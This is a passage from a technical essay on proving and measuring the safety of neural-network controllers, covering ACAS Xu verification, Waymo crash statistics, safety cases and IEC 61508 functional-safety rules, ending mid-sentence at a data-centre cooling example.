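VerSAILLE (Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes), the method of Teuber and colleagues, does this for much more complicated systems. It starts with an envelope that someone has already proved safe in differential dynamic logic. This logic describes the controller and the physical world as a single program. The toy car's full program and safety claim look like this:

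T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(v := ∗; ?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T})*] p > 0

The command v := ∗ sets the velocity to any number. The question mark introduces the envelope's test. The part in braces describes the physics, with a clock t that runs for at most T seconds. The rest of the notation appeared in the first section.

VerSAILLE then goes through three steps:

1. It uses ModelPlex to turn the envelope into a formula that says which actions are allowed in which states. For the car, the formula is p + Tv > 0.
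2. It combines this formula with the invariant to get a condition on the network: in every state that satisfies the invariant, the network's action must satisfy the formula. If g(p) is the velocity that the network outputs at position p, the condition is p > 0 → p + T·g(p) > 0.
3. A network verifier searches for a state where the invariant is true and the formula is false. If no such state exists, the network is safe for all time.

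We can justify the last step by replacing the free choice of v and the test with the command v := g(p). This gives a new program that describes the car with the network in control. If the network's output always passes the test, every run of the new program is also a run of the old one. The old proof covers every run of the old program, so it also covers the runs with the network in control.

The invariant also saves work. The network's behaviour at p = −5 doesn't matter, because the car never gets there.

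The third step is harder for real vehicles. Their envelopes include nonlinear conditions, such as a stopping distance that grows with the square of the speed, and combine many conditions with "and" and "or". The verifiers available to Teuber and colleagues could handle only linear conditions in a fixed format, so they built Mosaic, a second method that translates the problem into pieces that ordinary verifiers can process.

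Mosaic approximates each curve conservatively with straight lines. For example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s. A straight line between the values at 10 and 30 m/s gives 50 m at 20 m/s, but the true distance is 40 m. A verifier that used this line would report a violation if the car had 45 m to stop from 20 m/s, although it could stop in time.

Mosaic removes such false alarms with an exact check. Within each counterexample region, every ReLU unit is either always on or always off, so the network reduces to a linear formula. A solver can test the original curve against that formula without reasoning about the individual units. Teuber and colleagues proved that Mosaic reports a violation exactly when a real one exists in the input range under study.

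Mosaic also avoids analysing the same inputs repeatedly. In the aircraft study, it produced 19,000 separate questions for the verifier, whereas a naive translation could have produced up to 39 trillion.

### From one table to 45 networks

The ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems is the best-studied test of these methods, because researchers have examined both its original rules and the networks that imitate them. Its designers produced the rules by describing encounters between aircraft as a decision problem with random outcomes and having a computer work backwards through it to score each possible advisory. The 2 GB table for ACAS Xu had already been reduced, and *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) reports that the initial tables would have taken up hundreds of gigabytes.

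Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues wrote a control envelope for advisories to climb or descend and proved it safe in differential dynamic logic. As Teuber and colleagues recount, this work also showed that the original proposal for ACAS X was unsafe. The fault predated any use of a neural network, so a network that copied the original rules perfectly would have had the same fault.

For ACAS Xu, researchers compressed the table into 45 networks that take up 5 MB in total. Each network covers one combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each has six layers of 50 ReLU units.

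In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex and used it to prove open-loop properties of these networks, including that the network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. These networks have been a standard test for verifiers since then.

People chose the properties by judgement, though, and a network could satisfy all of them and still steer into another aircraft. Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021) make this criticism in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. They also object to closed-loop methods that give only a yes or no, because these methods classify a system as unsafe whenever an accident is possible, even if it is extremely unlikely.

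One method divides the possible states into cells and uses a verifier to list every advisory the network could give in each cell. It then assumes the worst advisory on the list and works backwards from the accidents to calculate an upper limit on their probability. Large cells make this limit needlessly high, so the method uses small cells mainly where the network's advice changes. The method has produced useful limits for collision avoidance networks loosely based on ACAS X.

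### Near collisions that open-loop checks missed

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, put the 45 networks into a closed loop with a model of two aircraft. They assumed easier conditions than a real system would face. The intruder flew straight at a constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft under control turned at exactly the advised rate without delay.

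The researchers worked backwards from near collisions, which were all the states in which the aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. They divided these states into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that led there. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which the system starts to operate. A path that reached this distance was a route from a normal start to a near collision.

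Bak and Tran made the search finite by rounding the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to a network. They could then run the network on each rounded state instead of reasoning about the network's units. The search usually found a near collision within a minute. When they replayed these encounters on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still came too close.

In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network's advice turned it back into danger. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. The intruder's bearing had just passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the error.

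Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so the attempt to prove safety covered only fast aircraft. It succeeded for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. A check of speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second found another near collision, at 964.1. The proof applies to the networks with rounded inputs, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would also have to install the rounding step.

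Simulation would have found some of these problems. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 near collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07. In 150 million simulations of the second kind, no near collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, so random testing missed the failure at 964.1 feet per second. Good average results, such as those Julian and colleagues reported for their network, don't rule out such failures.

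### Which climb and descend advisories are safe

Teuber and colleagues examined networks for the vertical version of the system, which tells pilots to climb or descend. Each network has six layers of 45 ReLU units and chooses among nine advisories. They used VerSAILLE and Mosaic to check whether the networks obeyed the envelope and invariant from Jeannin and colleagues.

Their main analysis assumes an intruder in level flight and covers height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and encounters between 6 and 40 seconds away. The researchers ran a separate check for each of eight advisories that the pilot might have received last, leaving out "clear of conflict", the message that no action is needed.

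| Previous advisory | Result | Time (hours) | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
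| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The two safe results mean that the advice never leads to a near collision if the encounter starts in a state that the invariant allows. Straight-line approximations alone would not have proved the first, because they produced false alarms that only Mosaic's exact check could remove. Both proofs also assume that the intruder stays level. When the researchers let it climb or descend, they found failures even after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

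Each region is a piece of the input space on which the network is linear. A region may be very small, so the region counts don't measure how likely an accident is. But the list of regions is complete for the range under study, so engineers could use it to retrain the network or decide where a fallback controller should take over.

In one of the failures, the network advised the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The two aircraft nearly collided six seconds after the second advisory. The envelope shows that better advice would have prevented the near-collision.

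Smaller networks of the same kind fail too. Sasaki and colleagues describe a version with five layers of 20 units. In their test, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder, descending towards the intruder's altitude at one of four speeds. CORA checked ten seconds of each encounter. When the pilot always responded in the worst way the advice allowed, CORA proved only the slowest descent safe and found a near collision in the other three.

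### The problem of scale

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters (its weights and constants), while NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1 has about 10 billion. Critics can fairly ask whether any of these proofs will ever apply to the networks that most need them.

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Each unit can be on or off, so a network with 270 units has up to 2²⁷⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁸¹. Verification is still possible in practice because most combinations are impossible and good bounds rule out many others at once, but there is no guarantee that this will keep working as networks grow.

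The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 units, which they considered the frontier for proofs that cover a network's whole input range. Comparable work on unbounded guarantees had not gone beyond 30 units. Verifiers can handle networks with hundreds of thousands of units when the question is narrower, such as whether tiny changes to one picture can alter its label, but such a check covers only a very small fraction of the possible inputs.

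The latest competitions show the same divide. The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 has 138 million parameters, but it is an image classifier in an open-loop contest. In the closed-loop tasks of ARCH-COMP 2026, no controller has many more than 500 hidden units, and no task lasts longer than 40 seconds. The verification tool CORA proved the specifications for 14 of the 23 tasks that Sasaki and colleagues list for it, disproved seven and could neither prove nor disprove the other two. One of the proofs worked only after the researchers shrank the set of starting states.

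The tools are improving quickly. Teuber and colleagues had to build Mosaic partly because verifiers accepted only linear conditions. The verification competition's new standard format allows nonlinear ones, and the 2026 contest included a nonlinear cruise control task. Vibecheck, the verifier that placed second, is largely the work of an AI model. Ladner and colleagues report that its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

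The replies to the objection that proof does not scale concern small controllers, which receive a few measured quantities and choose an action. A complete driving model is far larger, and for such models the objection is decisive at present.

### Controllers designed for verification

Designers can train a controller in a way that makes it easier to verify. In one ARCH-COMP task, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network with ordinary training, but 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points.

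Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, replace the usual neural network with a Boolean circuit. The circuit consists mostly of small lookup tables that take ones and zeros as inputs, and ordinary gradient-based training can still set the tables' contents. Because the controller rounds its inputs, the state space divides into a finite number of cells, and the controller takes one fixed action in each. A verifier can read off this action exactly, without estimating what thousands of units might output.

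ReachECO also repairs controllers that fail verification. Blocking the last action before an accident often isn't enough, because the accident may already be unavoidable. The repair then has to change an earlier decision.

ReachECO computes the reachable set forwards until it finds a cell from which the controller could cause an accident. It then looks for other actions that would keep the system safe from that cell. If none exist, it goes back one step and searches again, looking one step further ahead. Repairs for different accidents can require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one action per cell that meets all the requirements and stays close to the original behaviour.

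ReachECO then adds the corrections to the circuit as a patch. The controller behaves as before in every other cell, whereas retraining can change its behaviour everywhere and introduce new faults. The verifier checks the repaired controller again. If the reachable set stops growing without including an unsafe state, the safety guarantee holds for unlimited time.

Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise control circuits and obtained unbounded guarantees for all of them. This took 19 seconds on average when they gave ReachECO only the definition of a crash, and 2 seconds when they also gave it the distance at which a crash became unavoidable. Repeated retraining and verification of ReLU networks with Teuber and colleagues' tool took about 1,760 seconds, but those networks are a different kind of controller, so the repair method alone doesn't explain the difference. Repairing the circuits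 also raised their mean score on the original reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

In another task, a simulated car completed 1,000 runs without an accident, yet the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells and proved the result safe in 42 seconds. The violation may have been a rare danger that the simulations missed, or a result of the verifier's overestimates. If the overestimates were the cause, the repair was unnecessary but had little downside.

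The size of the network limits these methods less than its number of inputs does. The same is true of Bak and Tran's rounding method, which only needs to run the network and so works for any design. Each additional input multiplies the number of cells, and Sheikhi and Bak warn that rounding may not work for controllers with more inputs than ACAS Xu has. Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO only on systems with few dimensions and call handling more dimensions the most important remaining challenge.

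### Joining the two proofs

VerSAILLE checks the envelope with KeYmaera X and the network with a separate network verifier. Teuber and colleagues justified the step between the two checks with a proof on paper, so no program confirmed that both used the same condition.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness with two-part proofs. A network verifier shows that the network meets a condition, and a theorem prover shows that the whole system is safe with any controller that meets it. Engineers write the condition once, in a language called Vehicle. Vehicle translates it for the software that trains the network, for the verifier and for the theorem prover, which can be Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra.

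One example is a car in a crosswind. The wind can change by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The controller, a neural network, receives the current and previous readings and outputs a change in velocity. A theorem prover shows that the car never leaves the road if this output always stays within 1.25 of the previous reading minus twice the current one. The network has to satisfy this condition only when both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25. An engineer who replaces the network has to check the condition again but can keep the rest of the proof.

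The second example is a device that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network takes five measurements, such as the patient's age and the current concentration of the drug, and has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The current concentration plus the peak concentration added by the new dose must stay within a safe limit. If the limit were 20 mg per litre and the patient's current concentration were 12, the new dose could add at most 8 mg per litre at its peak.

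The doses are far enough apart that the concentration is already falling when each new dose arrives, so the total can never exceed the level at arrival plus the new dose's peak. Induction extends this to any number of doses. The proof takes about 1,200 lines in Rocq. It treats the body as a single volume of blood, and the training data came from simulations, so the example demonstrates the method but is far from a medical product.

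Vehicle reduces the risk of a mistake in connecting the two proofs. It doesn't speed up the verifier, so it doesn't help with networks that are too large to verify.

### Checking the proof during operation

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, leave part of a certificate's verification until the system is running. A certificate is a function, such as the barrier function h in the previous section, that proves a system is safe if it meets certain conditions throughout the state space. For complicated systems, designers often train a neural network to serve as the certificate, and must then verify that network too.

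Checking the whole space takes a lot of computation, most of it spent on states that the system will never visit. With 100 grid points along each of six dimensions, a verifier would have to examine 100⁶ points, or a trillion. A similar grid along a single path needs about 100. Nobody knows the path in advance, but a monitor can bound where the system can go in the next few seconds. Without access to the controller, the researchers' monitor computes this region at each step from the current state and the limits on the controller's actions, and looks for faults in the certificate there.

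They tried this on a simulated satellite that approaches another satellite and chooses its thrust every 0.1 seconds. For a certificate with eight layers of 16 units, full verification had not finished after two hours. The monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Looking further ahead exposed more faults in this certificate. The monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when looking 20 seconds ahead.

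A warning has to lead to a safe response, such as a switch to a backup controller. Henzinger and colleagues caution that this response may come too late if the system is already close to the edge of the safe region. Their method extends verification to certificates too large to check in advance, but like a guard, it needs a working fallback.

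## The case for relying on tests and operating records

The guard and the network proof both need a written specification and a model of the world. For a car approaching a wall, the specification and model fit on one line. On a city street, even a sensible rule such as "never cross a solid line" fails when a delivery van blocks the lane, and a list of exceptions would also have to cover police officers who wave traffic through and roads closed for a burst water main. In a hospital, a simple model like the one in the vancomycin proof leaves out most of what can go wrong with a patient.

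Supporters of a third position conclude that nobody can write down everything such a system must do, so engineers have to measure its safety instead. Engineers test the system in simulation and on tracks, release it in stages, and compare its accident record with people's. They set out the results in a structured argument called a safety case.

Developers of end-to-end driving add that written rules are brittle, because a rule covers only the situations its author imagined, and two rules that work well separately can conflict when both apply. A network trained on millions of video clips learns from what drivers do in situations that no rule covers, and it can often respond sensibly to a combination of them. Tesla replaced its written driving code with such a network.

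Waymo points out that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights. It argues that if the cars couldn't handle these situations, their crash rates would not be so far below those of human drivers. This argument doesn't require anyone to define the right response to each situation in advance, because a crash counts toward the cars' crash rate whatever caused it.

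### How many miles are enough

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and we want to know whether its true rate could be as high as F deaths per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, so the chance of n such miles in a row is (1 − F)ⁿ. When F is small, this is almost exactly e^(−Fn). If the result is below 5%, a fleet with rate F would very probably have killed someone by now, and we can rule out that rate with 95% confidence. The distance required is:

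n = −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3 / F

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the total distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

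Measuring the death rate takes much longer than ruling out a high one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, during which 96 people would be expected to die, before its death rate could be estimated to within 20%. They concluded that test driving alone could not show that a car was safe enough to release. More common accidents require far fewer miles. Human drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car's injury rate was no higher than theirs.

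In 2016 Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's had driven 271.3 million with no human driver. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but it doesn't establish how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Their figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and the death rate they use for comparison covers every kind of vehicle and road, including motorcycles and freeways. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

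### Waymo's record against human drivers

The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles its cars drove in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
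|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. If we treat the human rate as exact and allow only for chance, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. Waymo had about 183 crashes with any injury, so the interval for that reduction is narrower, from 79% to 85%.

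The comparison could be wrong by chance or because of how the researchers calculated the human crash rate. They used police records from the areas where Waymo operates, left out freeways and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Many crashes go unreported, so the researchers assumed that 32% of injury crashes were missing from the records. Without that correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

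The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes sense for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but doing better than the benchmark doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

An independent study supports the main result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, compared the crashes of driverless cars and human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies must report many scrapes that a human driver would ignore, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million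 miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Across all four cities studied, the injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

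Some of the reduction in injuries could be due to cars being empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag, compared with 66% of similar crashes between human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did. The airbag figures are therefore a more reliable guide to how well the cars avoid collisions.

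The difference between Waymo and human drivers also varies by type of crash. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 169 for human drivers and 88 for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did, while other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often. If abrupt braking by the robotaxis were causing many extra collisions, other drivers would probably have run into the back of them more often.

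These results apply to one company. Other American operators don't have to publish how many miles they drive, and IIHS says this makes it impossible to calculate their crash rates. Waymo's cars also have the separate checking layer described earlier, lidar, and remote staff who can advise them. Their record is strong evidence for the safety of that combination on the streets where they operate, but it provides little evidence about a learned driver without those protections.

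### How a safety case works

A developer has no crash record until its cars are on the road, so it needs another reason to believe that the first release is safe. A safety case states that reason as a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

Take the car that travels at 20 m/s and checks for obstacles every half second. The main claim might be that it will not hit a stationary obstacle on certain streets in dry weather. This would follow from three smaller claims:

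1. The sensors detect every stationary obstacle at least 50 m away.
2. The car starts to brake within half a second, after travelling at most 10 m.
3. The brakes slow the car by at least 5 m/s², so it stops within another 40 m.

Timing logs and brake tests could support the second and third claims. The first claim is harder to support, because no number of tests can show that the sensors detect every obstacle. If the car passed 3,000 detection tests without a miss, the formula above would give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000, provided the tests resembled what the car would meet on the road. The engineers would then have to weaken the first claim and argue that the remaining risk was acceptable.

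A mathematical proof could show that the car always stops in time if the three claims are true, but engineers would still need evidence for those claims.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case that covers the whole system throughout its life, including maintenance and software changes. It gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and developers have to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor then examines the safety case. The standard sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles.

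Under the standard, developers should also keep checking their assumptions after release, using measurements called safety performance indicators. For our car, one indicator could be the distance at which it first detects each obstacle. If cars on the road often detected obstacles only at 45 m, the first claim would be false, and the company would know this before a crash.

Waymo's safety case is meant to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo divides up the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and evaluates each new version of the system at the level of the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the company's operation of the service. It treats the crash record as a later check on whether this process works. A weakness is that Waymo decides what level of risk is reasonable, so much depends on how independent and critical the assessor is.

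Companies can also release a system gradually to limit the harm from a mistake in the safety case. In a new city, Waymo first drives with a specialist behind the wheel, then removes the specialist but carries only its own employees, and later opens the service to the public. In Houston, it carried more than 100,000 people from a waiting list before it let anyone with the app book a ride.

### When the software changes

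The calculation for 275 million miles assumes that the car stays the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to a system safety mailing list, quotes Lorenzo Strigini as saying that the argument also requires the system's use and surroundings to stay the same. Robotaxis meet neither condition, because companies update the software and expand to new cities, and retraining a network can change its behaviour anywhere.

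If each new version needed its own driving record, the distance required would depend on the kind of accident. The table is for a hypothetical fleet that drives 5 million miles a week and has no accidents of the kind in question. The table uses Waymo's human benchmarks for injuries and the national rate for deaths.

| Accident | Human rate, per million miles | Miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
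| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | About a day |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | About three weeks |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | About a year |

A company with a large fleet can quickly find out whether an update has made injuries as common as they are with human drivers, but it would have to keep the software unchanged for a year to find out the same about deaths.

Waymo combines the miles from all its versions because splitting them would weaken the statistics. It notes that researchers studying automatic emergency braking also combine data, often from several manufacturers' systems, and that most of its own miles are recent. It relies on its safety case to decide whether a particular version is ready.

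The combined miles driven by different versions of Waymo's software are evidence that the company's process has approved versions that were safe on average. To extend that conclusion to the next version, we have to assume that the process will catch new faults as well as it caught the old ones.

### Faults that an average can hide

Suppose Waymo's software had a fault that injured someone once every 10 million miles. It would have caused about 27 injury crashes by now, but the fault would not be apparent from the average rate. Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and would be 0.57 without the fault, and both are more than 80% below the human rate.

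Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one unusual road layout could cause the same error in all of them, whereas human drivers would not all make the same mistake there. Waymo has had to recall its software over specific faults while its average record remained good.

Supporters of testing reply that companies don't look only at averages. They can investigate each crash and near miss, and once they have fixed a fault, they can update every car. Separate figures for each type of crash can also reveal weaker results that an average hides. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer airbag crashes than expected overall, but their 9 head-on airbag crashes, against an expected 13, were not a statistically significant improvement. But such a breakdown depends on choosing the right categories, and investigators can only examine faults that have already appeared. A proof could rule out some faults before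 anyone encounters them, if the specification covers them.

### What simulators leave out

Simulation lets engineers test dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about fatal crashes, which are too rare to compare on the road. But the test included only crashes that people had caused, so it couldn't reveal new kinds of crashes that only the software would cause.

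Other simulators generate traffic instead of replaying known cases. *TeraSim* (2025) used one to test Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. Over about 6,000 runs, Autoware crashed once every 240 miles. The paper puts this at about 2,000 times the human rate, but it appears to have counted each human crash once, though most involve more than one vehicle. Using Waymo's national figure of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, the rate would be about 1,300 times the human one. On either measure, simulation found serious problems without endangering anyone.

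The simulator gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights. The test therefore couldn't reveal crashes caused by a camera missing a pedestrian. A perfect score would have shown only that the system planned well when given this information.

Tests on a real track can fill part of this gap. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware in simulation and at the University of Michigan's test track. Autoware showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for, and they found previously unknown dangerous situations.

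Some researchers try to get more information from fewer tests. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* describes a method using 118 selected situations of 15 seconds each, about half an hour of driving. The method weights each situation and converts the passes and failures into an estimated accident rate. If the situations were a random sample, 118 passes would show only that the failure rate was probably below about 2.5%. Any stronger conclusion depends on the selection and weights being right, which requires a good model of what happens on real roads.

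## The case for keeping learned components out of safety functions

Engineers who build chemical plants, presses and furnaces usually don't need a long operating record for a learned component, because they don't use it for safety functions. A neural network may adjust the plant to save energy or raise output, while a separate protection system with no learned components shuts the plant down if it detects danger.

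Slides from the Norwegian university NTNU (2024) show a simple protection system for a pressure vessel, with pressure sensors, a programmable safety controller and a shutdown valve. The controller closes the valve if the pressure passes a limit. The system reacts only to the pressure, so engineers can replace a neural network that controls the vessel without changing the protection system. Simplex also lets an unproved controller control the equipment, but its guard checks the actions that controller proposes.

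This works only if the two systems share no faults. If both read the same broken gauge, the network could drive the pressure up and the protection system would do nothing. One set of rules for equipment under the ISO 13577 standards, reproduced by the Czech product regulation site nlfnorm.cz, therefore requires the protective sensors to be independent of the process control system. It also requires the circuits to be unpowered in the safe state.

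### How reliable the protection must be

The general standard for such systems is IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. Engineers first estimate the risk of running the plant without protection, then work out how often the protection may fail. The standard divides the answer into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lüth (2025), in *Systems of High Safety and Security*, a university lecture, gives the limits:

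| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

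Lüth works through the case of a chemical plant. Without protection, the process goes wrong once in five years, and one such failure in 100 kills someone. That is one death in 500 years. The tolerable risk is one in a million per year, so the protection may fail at most this often when needed:

0.000001 / (0.01 × 0.2) = 0.0005

That is one failure in 2,000, which falls within SIL 3.

If a learned controller took over the plant and made it go wrong once a year instead of once every five years, the protection would have to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, which is the border of SIL 4. A controller that ran the plant more smoothly and cut failures to one every 50 years would lower the requirement to SIL 2. The safety claim therefore still contains one assumption about the network, which is how often it makes the plant go wrong. Operators can check this assumption by counting shutdowns,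 which is much easier than checking a claim that the network never makes a dangerous mistake.

Tests alone can't easily show that the protection is good enough. By the formula in the previous section, engineers would need 6,000 realistic demands without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 2,000 demands. The plant would take 30,000 years to produce that many. Engineers can stage demands in a laboratory, but they judge software mostly by how carefully people designed and checked it.

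### Why trained networks fit the software standards badly

IEC 61508 treats every software error as systematic, meaning that it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Adding a second copy of the program doesn't help. Lüth gives the chance that two systems both fail as

P(both fail) = P(common cause) + P(A fails) × P(B fails)

For two copies of one program, the first term equals the chance that the program fails. Developers therefore have to keep errors out of the program. At SIL 3 they test exhaustively and may use formal methods. At SIL 4 they use formal methods, and a separate organisation assesses the work.

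Much of this checking depends on tracing. A requirement such as "close the valve above 10 bar" is linked to the lines of code that implement it, and those lines are linked to the tests that check them. An assessor can follow these links in both directions to find a requirement that nobody implemented, or code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. DO-178C, the standard for software on board aircraft, also relies on tracing.

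In a trained network, individual weights can't be traced to requirements, so no requirement explains why a weight is 0.31 rather than 0.29. An assessor can trace the code that multiplies and adds the weights, but the same code would run just as well with weights that made the network useless. Under DO-178C, developers must also show that their tests exercised the structure of the code. A few inputs can run every line of a network's code, but the results show almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs.

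For small controllers, the envelope proofs described earlier avoid this problem because they verify one requirement for the whole network without explaining individual weights.

Lüth explains that until recently, developers could not leave a known bug in safety software on the grounds that it would rarely matter. A network that recognises traffic signs is right only with a certain probability, so a standard that allows such networks has to accept arguments about probability. Lüth fears that developers will then use the same arguments to excuse ordinary bugs that they should have fixed.

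### What IEC 61508 says about AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 strongly discourages the use of AI above SIL 1 but does not ban it, though people often cite it as a ban. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the standard marks AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and neither recommends it nor advises against it at SIL 1. A developer who uses a technique marked "not recommended" has to justify the choice to the assessor.

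The entry is also narrow. Its full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it appears in a table of software design techniques. It doesn't cover a neural network that performs the safety function itself. Another part of the standard even says AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way". *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standards work, concludes that IEC 61508 contains "no usable information" on the subject. The tracing requirements were always the bigger obstacle for a trained network.

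### Cooling a data centre

Google's data centres show how much a learned component can achieve while people control the limits. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that DeepMind and Google built to run the cooling equipment. The 2016 version only made recommendations. Operators found that carrying them out took too much effort, so the new version acts directly.

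Every five minutes, the system goes through these steps:

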